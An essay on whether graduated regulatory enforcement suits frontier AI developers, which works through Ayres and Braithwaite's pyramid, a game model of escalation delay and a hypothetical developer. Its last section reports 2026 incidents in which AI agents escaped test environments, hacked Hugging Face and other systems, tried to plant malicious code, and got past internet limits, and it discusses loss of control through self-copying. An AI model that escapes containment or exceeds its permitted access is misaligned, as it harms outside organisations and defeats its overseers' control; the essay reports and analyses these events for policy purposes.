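# Whether graduated enforcement works when one AI violation may be catastrophic

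## What is graduated enforcement, and why might AI be a hard case for it?

Under graduated enforcement, a regulatory agency first responds to a violation with advice or a warning, and moves to fines, prosecution or closure only if milder measures fail. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the idea its standard form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which pictured it as an enforcement pyramid with persuasion at the base and loss of licence at the top. A later article, *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, describes theirs as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement.

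The book was an attempt to settle an old dispute. Most academics who studied regulation believed that corporations obey the law only when they face tough sanctions, while most regulators believed that gentle persuasion works. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each belief was true of some firms some of the time, and they proposed using persuasion and sanctions in sequence instead of choosing between them.

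That sequence works only if the agency and the firm expect to deal with each other again and someone can repair the harm done in the meantime. Both conditions usually hold, at least roughly, for a nursing home with poor hygiene. They seem less likely to hold for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, if a single training run or product launch might do irreversible damage.

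### The rungs of the pyramid

The book's example is a pyramid with six layers. At the base, an inspector explains what the law requires and tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter. Next comes a civil penalty, a fine that doesn't require a criminal conviction, and then criminal prosecution. If the firm still doesn't comply, the agency temporarily shuts the plant or suspends its licence. At the peak, the agency permanently revokes the licence, which Ayres and Braithwaite call corporate capital punishment. The area of each layer represents its share of all enforcement activity, so the wide base shows that most enforcement is persuasion.

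They cared more about the shape than about this list. A ladder that suits factory safety or pollution might not suit banking. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) includes a version with a seventh rung, an administrative notice between the warning letter and the civil penalty.

The purpose of enforcement also changes as it escalates. Persuasion appeals to a manager's sense of responsibility, and penalties appeal to self-interest. Suspension and revocation work without either appeal because they take away the firm's means of offending. Ayres and Braithwaite included them for firms that no threat will deter. Some regulators told Braithwaite about nursing-home owners who resented official instructions so much that they let the government put them out of business.

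The book has a second pyramid for whole industries. A government starts by letting an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it requires each firm to write its own rules, which the state then approves and enforces. The next level is detailed government rules with punishment at the agency's discretion, and the top level is the same rules with automatic punishment. The prospect of stricter rules for everyone gives an industry association a reason to discipline its worst members.

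### Why the top sanction should be severe and rare

Ayres and Braithwaite want the top sanction, the most severe measure a regulator can take, to be frightening, and they expect that regulators will almost never use it as a result. A firm that ignores an inspector's advice knows that harsher measures will follow and that each refusal brings it closer to losing its business, so its best option is to agree early. If no harsher measures could follow, the firm might gain by stalling, because it would postpone the cost of complying and might negotiate a weaker requirement.

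A severe sanction does not achieve this alone. If an agency's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it will find this politically impossible except in extraordinary cases, and the station's owners know it. So the pyramid needs enough steps below the most severe sanction that the agency always has a response in proportion to the offence. The argument comes from game theory, where a player who cooperates first and retaliates against cheating often does best over repeated rounds.

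The book also makes a psychological argument, using an imagined taxpayer called Smith. Smith thinks of a way to cheat, but the thought of trouble with the tax office stops him, and he then dwells on being an honest man. A month later an auditor finds an innocent mistake and treats him as a crook, so Smith decides to fight. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that punishment works best when everyone knows about it and nobody has to mention it.

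Part of the inspiration for graduated enforcement was a survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found a cluster that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences. Ayres and Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns", but conceded that the survey could not measure how well any of them achieved its goals. A power may go unused because firms obey for fear of it or because the agency dares not use it, and we can't tell which from a count of sanctions.

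*Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite's short early statement of the theory, acknowledges this and asks for fieldwork before anyone relies on the theory. *Responsive regulation*, on his website, lists later studies that he regards as evidence that the approach works. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research in which nonviolent civilian resistance succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, and concludes that the big-gun idea fails as a general theory of social action. That evidence concerns political violence, so it bears only loosely on licences and fines. A more practical limit, noted in Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (2005), is that big sticks are expensive and require a capable state.

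After the near-meltdown at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear power industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to raise safety standards. According to Gunningham and Sinclair, some plants ignored its education, nagging and shaming, and after five frustrating years the institute turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency with the power to close a plant. They conclude that the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid may depend on the peak. That seems right, but the case also shows that enforcement can stay at the lower levels for years, even in an industry where one accident might be irreparable.

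### Why begin at the bottom

The simplest reason to try persuasion first is that it costs less than punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite write that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes by habit will spend more time in court than in mines. An agency that spends less on lawyers can inspect more firms.

Inspectors also learn more when they are friendly than when they arrive like police officers. Braithwaite watched coal-mine safety directors take inspectors aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and show them the files that proved it. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspections rarely passed without a useful tip from a member of staff. These informants were partly trying to avoid punishment themselves, so the agency still had to punish sometimes.

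Starting with mild measures also avoids antagonizing firms that intend to comply. People who take pride in their work resent an official who presumes the worst of them, and resentful firms learn to share legal tactics. Ayres and Braithwaite quote Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War. He estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey if the threat to the evaders was credible. This is one official's impression, but it explains why the theory needs both mild measures at first and severe ones in reserve.

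Much of this applies to AI, and some of it applies more strongly. The company that trained an unreleased model has most of the information a regulator would need about it, so a hostile relationship could cut off the regulator's access to that information. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued for relying heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and this applies to AI at least as well as to coal mining.

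### An AI developer on the ladder

Suppose a country's law requires developers to test each new AI model, before launch, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A company called Marlow Systems is behind schedule for a launch, so it skips the test and puts the model on sale.

An employee tells the regulator two weeks later. An official meets Marlow's managers, who apologise and promise to run the test within six weeks, but they don't run it. The regulator sends a warning letter with a thirty-day deadline, and Marlow replies that its engineers are busy and that an older model passed a similar test. The regulator imposes a civil penalty, which Marlow contests for three months and then pays out of one week's revenue. Prosecutors bring a criminal case that lasts nine months. The regulator suspends Marlow's licence to offer the model only after the conviction, when the test has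 still not been run, and it could still revoke the licence.

Ayres and Braithwaite would expect the case to end much sooner, most likely at the meeting or the letter, because Marlow can see that harsher sanctions would follow. The theory also allows a regulator to start higher on the ladder. Ayres and Braithwaite want sanctions to fit the seriousness of the offence, and Braithwaite describes the low start as a presumption. Still, the order of the rungs matters here because the model stays in service until the fifth.

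On this timetable, the untested model has been on sale for about fifteen months by the time of the suspension. Suppose, for illustration, that each month on sale carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe while enforcement was still escalating would then be 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5 percent. An agency could accept that risk of a minor harm to keep good relations with the industry, but it might not accept the same risk of a very large harm, which no later penalty would undo.

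### Violation, incident, precursor and catastrophe

Marlow committed a violation on launch day, and would have done so even if the model were harmless. An incident, by contrast, is an event that causes harm or a near miss, whether or not anyone broke a rule. It would be an incident, for example, if a customer coaxed dangerous laboratory instructions out of the model and the police caught him in time.

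A precursor is an observable event or condition that makes a catastrophe more likely before it happens. The customer's success would be a precursor, and so would a test result showing that the model can give such instructions, even though the result injures nobody and may breach no duty. A catastrophe is harm so large or lasting that no later sanction or compensation could repair it.

The categories overlap only partly, and the differences matter for enforcement. Filing a form late is a violation but not a precursor to anything. A company may also obey every rule while its model acquires a dangerous ability that the rules do not mention. Under the standard pyramid, regulators respond to violations and to how the firm behaves after they find them, so they can be slow to notice a precursor that no rule covers.

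### Three kinds of harm that nobody could undo

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They are stored as a computer file, and whoever holds them can run the model. If a developer publishes them, or a thief copies them, no authority can be sure of recovering every copy, and people who hold one can strip out safeguards and use the model on their own machines. The regulator can still punish the developer, but revoking its licence does not affect the copies. The model may turn out to be harmless, but if it turns out to be dangerous, losing the weights has removed the means of preventing a catastrophe.

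A model might also help someone carry out an attack that kills a great many people, for example by guiding a person with modest training through producing a pathogen. The deaths would be irreversible, and a contagious pathogen might keep spreading after the attacker was arrested. One conversation might provide enough help, and the developer might learn of it only from news of the attack.

Loss of control, the most contested of the three, means that an AI system pursues a course of action its developers and the authorities can no longer stop or correct. This could happen because the system has copied itself to computers they do not know about, or because people have come to depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Enforcement puts pressure on the company through its money, managers and licence, which achieves little if the company can no longer stop the system.

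No AI catastrophe of this kind has occurred. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, but those incidents fell well short of a catastrophe. Informed people's estimates of the probability of one range from negligible to alarmingly high. Anyone who thinks the probability is negligible has little reason to depart from the ordinary pyramid.

Writers on regulation had identified the general problem before it came up with AI. Gunningham and Sinclair generally support escalation, but in *Designing Smart Regulation*, from the late 1990s, they describe two situations in which it is inappropriate. The first is a serious risk of irreversible loss or catastrophic damage, because a species may be extinct or a nuclear plant may have exploded before the regulator learns how far it needs to escalate. In this situation, they suggest applying several controls at once instead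 of in turn. The second is when the regulator has only one chance to influence the firm, in which case they think a tougher first response may be justified. Ayres and Braithwaite also accept that persuasion fails with a calculating offender whom the agency will never deal with again.

When Gunningham and Sinclair restated the exception for catastrophe in 2017, they added the word "imminent", so that it covered a serious risk of *imminent* irreversible loss. Before that, a regulator could depart from the pyramid if the possible harm was grave enough. Under the new wording, the regulator would also need grounds for thinking that the harm was close. In Marlow's case, the best evidence of whether it was close would have come from the test that the company skipped.

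## What does the enforcement pyramid assume about repetition and repair?

The case for starting with mild measures rests partly on a game theory model in which a regulator and a firm interact repeatedly. The model explains how the prospect of later punishment can make a firm comply now. It also gives a rough idea of how slowly a regulator can escalate before the threat stops working, and how much can go wrong during the escalation.

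### The enforcement dilemma

The political scientist John Scholz published the model in 1984, and Ayres and Braithwaite built on it. Scholz imagined a factory that emits sulphur and an agency that wants to remove the sulphur from the air. The factory can serve the purpose of the rules or evade it. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches, or be strict and enforce every rule. The table gives the factory's yearly cost and the sulphur removed for each combination of choices.

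| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Factory evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Each side is tempted to exploit the other. The factory saves $1 million by evading while the agency is flexible. The agency gains 25 tons if it waits until the factory has installed a new process and then insists on the official equipment as well. In any single year, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. But if both refuse, the factory pays $3 million and the agency removes only 75 tons, which is worse for both than cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

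Repetition can solve this problem. Under a strategy called tit-for-tat, the agency starts flexible, turns strict after the factory evades, and becomes flexible again once the factory complies. On Scholz's figures, a factory that evades for one year saves $1 million, but must then comply for a year under a strict agency, which costs $2 million more than usual. A factory that keeps evading pays an extra $1 million in every year after the first. Either way, evasion is not worthwhile for a factory that values next year's dollar at more than fifty cents today.

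The agency also loses in the first year of evasion, when 50 tons of sulphur that cooperation would have removed stay in the air. Scholz thought this tolerable, and saw it as an advantage of tit-for-tat that an agency facing a persistent evader "gets stuck with the sucker payoff only once". That seems right for sulphur, because the agency's results add up over many years and good years can outweigh a bad one. But if the bad year might bring a catastrophe, being stuck once could be enough to lose everything the agency was set up to protect.

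The assumption about repetition fits AI better than the assumption about repair. Cooperation in the model depends on how likely the players think another round is. The survey of 96 Australian agencies partly supports this, since agencies prosecuted less when they regulated few firms in a single industry and the same inspectors kept dealing with the same companies. Ayres and Braithwaite note that these conditions also make it easier for firms to capture or corrupt the agency. An agency for frontier developers would probably meet all of these conditions, since it would deal with a handful of companies year after year. But the dangerous act may happen only once. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the agency will deal with the company again, but nobody will be able to take the weights back.

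### How long the regulator can wait

The agency in Scholz's game retaliates after one round, but an agency with a pyramid takes longer because it tries several milder measures before the top sanction. A simplified version of the game shows how this delay affects deterrence.

Suppose a violation gains the firm g in each period, perhaps by saving the cost of a safety test. The regulator climbs the ladder for k periods and then imposes the top sanction. From then on, the firm is worse off by L in every period than if it had complied. Assume for now that the lower rungs cost the firm nothing. The firm discounts the future, valuing a dollar one period from now at δ dollars today, where δ is less than one.

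A firm that violates until the top sanction arrives collects g in each of the first k periods. In today's money this is worth

g + gδ + gδ² + … + gδᵏ⁻¹ = g(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

It then loses L in every later period, which in today's money is worth δᵏL/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as violating when the gain is no larger than the loss. The factor 1 − δ cancels, which leaves

g(1 − δᵏ) ≤ δᵏL.

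Suppose g = 1, L = 2 and δ = 0.9. If the ladder lasts ten periods, the firm gains 6.5 by violating and loses 7.0, so it complies. If the ladder lasts eleven periods, the firm gains 6.9 and loses 6.3, so it violates. The extra period stops the threat from deterring the firm, although the sanction at the top is the same.

A harsher sanction allows a longer ladder. With L = 20, the threat still works if the regulator takes 28 periods to reach the sanction, but fails at 29. Severity is a weak substitute for speed, though, because making the sanction ten times as harsh lengthens the workable ladder less than threefold. A regulator that reaches the sanction in only two periods can use a much milder one, since an L of about 0.24 is then enough to make compliance the better choice.

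The inequality makes the regulator's task look easier than it is, because it compares only a firm that always complies with one that violates in every period. A shrewder firm facing the ten-period ladder would violate for nine periods, gain 6.1 and start complying just before the top sanction arrived. Langbein and Kerwin showed in 1985 that a rational firm will often put off compliance and negotiate. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of this work, and their answer is that penalties should rise at every step, along with more frequent inspections and monitoring by trade unions, until delay is no longer profitable. That would work if the lower rungs removed the firm's gain, but persuasion and a warning letter remove none of it, so a firm can still profit from delay until the first fine.

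### Exposure

Exposure is the probability that a catastrophe occurs while enforcement is still escalating. In this model, exposure comes from firms that the threat of enforcement does not deter, since a firm that complies from the start creates none.

Suppose, for illustration, that each period of violation carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If the firm violates throughout the ten-period ladder, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If the regulator uses the harsher sanction to extend the ladder to 28 periods, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁸, or about 43 percent. Both ladders deter a rational firm that considers only complying throughout or violating throughout, but the longer one is much more dangerous if the firm doesn't reason that way.

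The prospect of losing 20 instead of 2 may persuade more firms to comply, but only faster enforcement limits exposure by shortening a violation already under way. A regulator with a harsher sanction need not wait longer to use it. If it still waits only ten periods, deterrence is more secure and exposure stays at 18 percent. If it waits the full 28, the arrangement is safer overall only if the harsher sanction cuts the share of firms that ignore the threat by more than half.

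Ayres and Braithwaite recommend "patient but inexorable escalation", with plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step. They think this patience earns the regulator a reputation for justice, and they are probably right. In a nursing home with a poor record of care, waiting prolongs the poor care by some weeks, but in the model it raises the chance of catastrophe.

Detection also takes time, and the danger begins with the violation, which may be long before an official hears of it. In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) describe English fisheries enforcement, where inspectors could check only a very small proportion of boats and landings, and nobody could determine how many infringements went undetected. In such a setting, a regulator that moves from warning to suspension within a week might still be acting a year after the violation.

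### If the catastrophe also ends the game for the firm

So far the firm has been indifferent to the catastrophe. Suppose instead that the catastrophe would destroy the firm, and that the firm would lose as much as it does under the top sanction. Violating for one more period then carries a 2 percent risk of losing L in every later period. With L = 2, the expected loss is 0.36, which is less than the gain of 1, so the danger alone doesn't stop the firm. With L = 20, the expected loss is 3.6, and a firm that understood the risk would comply even without a regulator.

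This is some reason for optimism about very valuable companies, which have a great deal to lose from their own disasters. But it depends on the company's estimate of the risk. If managers think the chance is half a percent per period when it is really 2 percent, they expect to lose 0.9 and will take the gain of 1. The company also counts only its own losses, and its shareholders lose no more in a catastrophe that kills a million people than in one that only bankrupts the company.

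The catastrophe might also leave nobody able to punish the firm. If managers give no weight to their own losses in such an event, a later sanction deters them slightly less, because the regulator may never get to impose it. In the example, the 2 percent risk lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.882, and the longest ladder that still deters falls from ten periods to nine. A developer that expects to win a race against its rivals might discount later sanctions far more heavily.

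The end of the game matters much more for the public, because retaliation under tit-for-tat is useful only if it changes what the firm does in later rounds.

### Firms that violate by mistake

The inequality describes a choice, but firms also break rules without choosing to. Suppose that Marlow Systems, the imaginary developer that skipped its weapons test, had run the test, but with a software error that recorded every dangerous answer as a refusal. Its managers would believe they were complying, so they wouldn't be weighing g against L. A harsher sanction might have led them to hire a second team of testers a year earlier, but it wouldn't change what they did while nobody suspected the error.

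Ayres and Braithwaite recognised incompetence as a separate cause of violations, and proposed that the regulator persuade management to accept advice from consultants. For an honest mistake, this is likely to work better than a fine. But it takes time, and during that time the firm creates the same risk as one that violates for profit.

Baldwin and Black report that Braithwaite later went further and recommended treating different kinds of firms differently. The regulator should negotiate with virtuous firms, threaten calculating ones, and incapacitate incompetent or irrational ones, for instance by revoking their licences. He still thought that it should begin by negotiating. Baldwin and Black remark that this "breaks fundamentally with the game-theory roots" of the strategy, since tit-for-tat assumes that every player is rational.

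It also requires the regulator to know what kind of firm it is dealing with. The 1992 book gave good reasons to doubt that regulators can know this. It argued that most business people have both profit-seeking and law-abiding selves, and that irrational firms are so rare and so hard to identify in advance that trying persuasion first may still be best. When Marlow promised to run its test within six weeks and then didn't, its managers might have been stalling or disorganised. An official could need months to find out which, and the model would be on sale in the meantime.

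### What the theorists say about grave hazards

The enforcement chapter of *Responsive Regulation* treats the gravity of an offence mainly as a question of how much punishment is proportionate. Ayres and Braithwaite want a fitting sanction for the worst offences as well as the mildest. This gives a regulator grounds for treating a grave violation severely, but an agency could meet this standard by punishing long after the harm.

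One passage in the chapter bears on timing. To explain why escalation can work after a first threat has failed, the book quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on conventional warfare. Schelling argued that a defender can still show that a threat is in force after an attack has begun, "if the aggressive move takes time". Some violations by AI developers would take time, such as training a forbidden model over several months, and the regulator would have a chance to escalate before the model exists. But a company can publish a file of weights in an afternoon, which leaves the regulator little time to escalate.

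In the later *Responsive Excellence*, Braithwaite (2015) wants regulators to act on early signs of disaster. He discusses an oil rig that leaked into the Timor Sea for 74 days in 2009, which he blames on the contractor Halliburton's cementing of the well. He argues that Australian regulators could have required Halliburton to hire engineers to report on what it was doing about similar work on dozens of rigs around the world. He thinks this might have prevented the Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico a year later. He compares the skill involved to that of a doctor who recognises the first case of an epidemic, and he admits that regulators would often be wrong. Hindsight also makes the example look easier than it was. The measure he proposes is mild, but it would have come early and was aimed at preventing the next accident rather than responding to the last one.

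The exception that Gunningham and Sinclair make for irreversible or catastrophic harm fits their broader principle better than it may seem. They prefer the least intrusive measure *that works*, which gives regulators no reason to start with a warning if the harm may happen before anyone knows whether the warning has worked. Their alternative is to impose several controls at once, but elsewhere in the same article they warn against using every instrument together, because firms can absorb only so many requirements and public agencies can pay for only so many inspections.

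Gunningham and Sinclair also describe a way to keep escalation but make it faster. Australian industry agreed to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If it missed its targets, a system of tradeable quotas already written into law would take effect automatically, well before the country came near the limit set by its international commitments. Gunningham and Sinclair call this gap a buffer zone, and they want a wider one where failure would matter more. In terms of the model, the automatic step shortens k because no official has to decide anything. This suits a chemical whose use changes gradually and can be measured, but it is harder to leave a margin for a danger that arrives in one step.

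Baldwin and Black agree that when a regulator is controlling potentially catastrophic risks, climbing layer by layer may not be feasible, and the right response may be to go straight to the higher levels. They think an analysis of risk can also justify severe measures early on for lesser dangers. They argue the point about catastrophe briefly and on logical grounds, and give no case in which gradual escalation led to a catastrophe. Their own research, about fifty interviews on enforcement at the British environment department, covered matters such as fly-tipping, pesticides and cattle identification.

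Their practical objections have more evidence behind them, and several concern repetition. In some industries, the regulator meets each firm too rarely to escalate sanctions step by step. In others, several agencies share the work, and firms can't tell which of them to listen to. Some sanctions are so severe that nobody believes the agency would use them. An agency supervising a few large AI companies would avoid the first problem, might avoid the second if the law gave one body clear authority, and could easily face the third.

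A further criticism, which Baldwin and Black take from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, matters more for AI. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator responds to how cooperative the firm is rather than how serious the violation is. It may treat a firm that has caused widespread harm mildly because the firm apologises, and punish a stubborn firm harshly for something trivial. Yeung is concerned with fairness and proportion, but where one violation may be catastrophic, this is also a safety problem, because the regulator may be too lenient with a cooperative developer that is selling a dangerous model.

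### How much survives if regulators skip rungs

Defenders of the pyramid have a good reply to much of this. Starting at the bottom is a presumption that a regulator can set aside when the facts are against it. An inspector who finds gas in a mine does not have to begin with persuasion. On this reading, the theory already allows an exception for catastrophe, and critics have attacked a rigid version that no sensible official would follow.

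The reply works well as long as the exceptions are rare. Suppose a mine inspectorate finds a thousand violations a year, ten of which could kill everyone underground. It can go straight to severe measures for those ten and start with persuasion for the other 990. Most of its dealings with mine managers will still be friendly, and the threat of severe measures will be more credible because people have seen them used.

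An agency that regulates frontier developers might be in a different position. Suppose it supervises five companies under twenty legal duties, twelve of which the legislature wrote to prevent a catastrophe. If the agency skips the lower levels of the pyramid whenever a company breaches one of those twelve, persuasion is no longer its normal first response. It still tries persuasion first for late reports and incomplete records, where this is useful but was never controversial.

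Some reasons for starting low would matter less to such an agency. Prosecuting by habit is expensive for an inspectorate with thousands of mines, but five companies can generate only a limited number of court cases. Keeping information flowing would matter more, since a company that expects immediate, severe punishment for its gravest violations has a strong motive to hide them. Baldwin and Black also observe that a regulator may find it hard to move back down the pyramid, because punishment damages the relationship on which milder measures depend. The agency and the developer would have to keep working together after each dispute, possibly for decades.

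Frequent skipping would also change how the threat works. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite contrasts passive deterrence, which comes from the mere existence of a penalty, with dynamic deterrence, in which the firm sees the pressure rise. He considers passive deterrence rather ineffective and relies on escalation instead. But if the first violation may be catastrophic, the firm has to comply before any pressure has risen, so the regulator must rely on passive deterrence. Deterrence could still work, since the game in this section shows that a quick and certain sanction can deter a rational firm even if it is mild, but the pyramid's distinctive contribution would be smaller.

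More of the theory still applies if the regulator treats stopping the activity and punishing the firm as separate decisions. It could insist that a dangerous model come off the market immediately, however cooperative the developer is, and still begin with persuasion on everything else, such as how the violation happened and how the company will prevent another. An honest firm would lose some revenue but wouldn't have to defend itself against an accusation. This partly answers Yeung's objection, because the regulator would stop the activity as quickly as the hazard requires and base the severity of punishment on the firm's conduct.

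A regulator may not need to skip any rungs if it can climb them quickly enough. Suppose a government will accept a 1 percent total risk of catastrophe. If each month of violation carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, even one month is too long. If the monthly chance is one in ten thousand, the regulator has a hundred months and can follow the ordinary pyramid. At one in a thousand, the figure assumed earlier for Marlow Systems, it has ten months. That is enough for the meeting, the warning letter and the contested fine, but not for the nine-month prosecution that came next. The regulator would have to go straight from the fine to suspension, or suspend the licence first and settle the question of fault afterwards.

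## How quickly did authorities respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) at several companies escaped their developers' test environments, and some broke into other organisations' computers. The best-known break-in lasted less than three days. The first formal request for information from a regulator followed about six weeks later, and the first government lawsuit about four months later. These real dates can be compared with the invented ones in the Marlow example.

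### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on some experimental models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack began during a test on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, while OpenAI's August technical report dates the break-in itself to 11–13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to the court filing described in An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, and the damage seems to have been limited.

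Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and told the public the next day, a week after the attack had ended.

Other announcements followed OpenAI's. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It disclosed them on 30 July, although Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident on 25–28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic and contained the incident within about an hour.

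In another incident at OpenAI in September, an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. An escape from a test environment is a plausible precursor to catastrophe because loss of control could begin the same way.

### The European Commission

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents privately before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission couldn't yet compel answers, because its power to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that an association of small technology firms complained that Europe had met the attack with "silence". The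 complaint was unfair to the officials who were talking to the companies, though outsiders could see little of those talks.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers who deal with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29–30 August.

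More than thirty companies received requests, many of them about copyright. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, as dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports.

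On 6 November, four months after the agents reached Hugging Face, the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, this time specifically about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

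The AI Office practises graduated enforcement, whether or not it uses that term. On its help page about the new powers, the European Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as "a first tool of choice". If dialogue fails, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safety measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request for information can be fined only if it also fails to answer a second request. In November, Virkkunen said that the first actions are always requests for information, and that investigations might follow.

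It is also unclear whether the incidents were violations. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models on the market, and these agents were still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the European market. OpenAI could contest any Commission fine on this ground, and a court might take a long time to decide.

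### American authorities and the California lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies. One of its officials confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it probably wasn't a response to the attack.

State officials acted more visibly. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, most likely on 30 September, and sued on 16 November.

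Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its safety measures. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He is suing under general law instead of a statute written for AI, claiming that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair business practices. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

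He also says that the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to An ninh Thủ đô, the number is based on the complaint's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had publicly disclosed 27 of these cases. The number doesn't show how serious the other incidents were, and the state says it can't tell because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

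OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened. It had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

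No court has tested the state's allegations. By late November, no ruling, settlement or fine had been reported in the case, and the AI Office had not announced any finding that either company broke the AI Act.

### What the companies did in the same months

The table counts days from 9 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date (2026) | Day | Authorities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 12 | | OpenAI announces that its agents carried out the attack |
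| 31 July | 22 | European Commission confirms talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | |
| 18 August | 40 | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 24 August | 46 | AI Office sends first formal requests | |
| 28 August | 50 | | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| 3 September | 56 | | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | 78 | | By this date, OpenAI has announced a second, broader pause |
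| 30 September | 83 | California serves its subpoena (probable date) | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 6 November | 120 | AI Office asks how many incidents there were | |
| 16 November | 130 | California sues OpenAI | |

In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described its first pause and placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level under its safety framework. The company began releasing Astra, with restrictions, ten days after the AI Office's first requests. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

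The companies acted without orders from any regulator, although they may have acted partly because they expected one to step in. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume its paused work only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

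Supporters of graduated enforcement can cite much from these months in its favor. The incidents were alarming but limited in their effects, and they happened repeatedly, so companies and regulators could learn from them. The companies told the Commission about the first cases before the public knew, which is the kind of openness Ayres and Braithwaite expected when a regulator starts with dialogue. The AI Office sent formal requests only 22 days after gaining the power to do so. Companies stopped some of their most dangerous work without an order, and regulators still have every severe measure in reserve.

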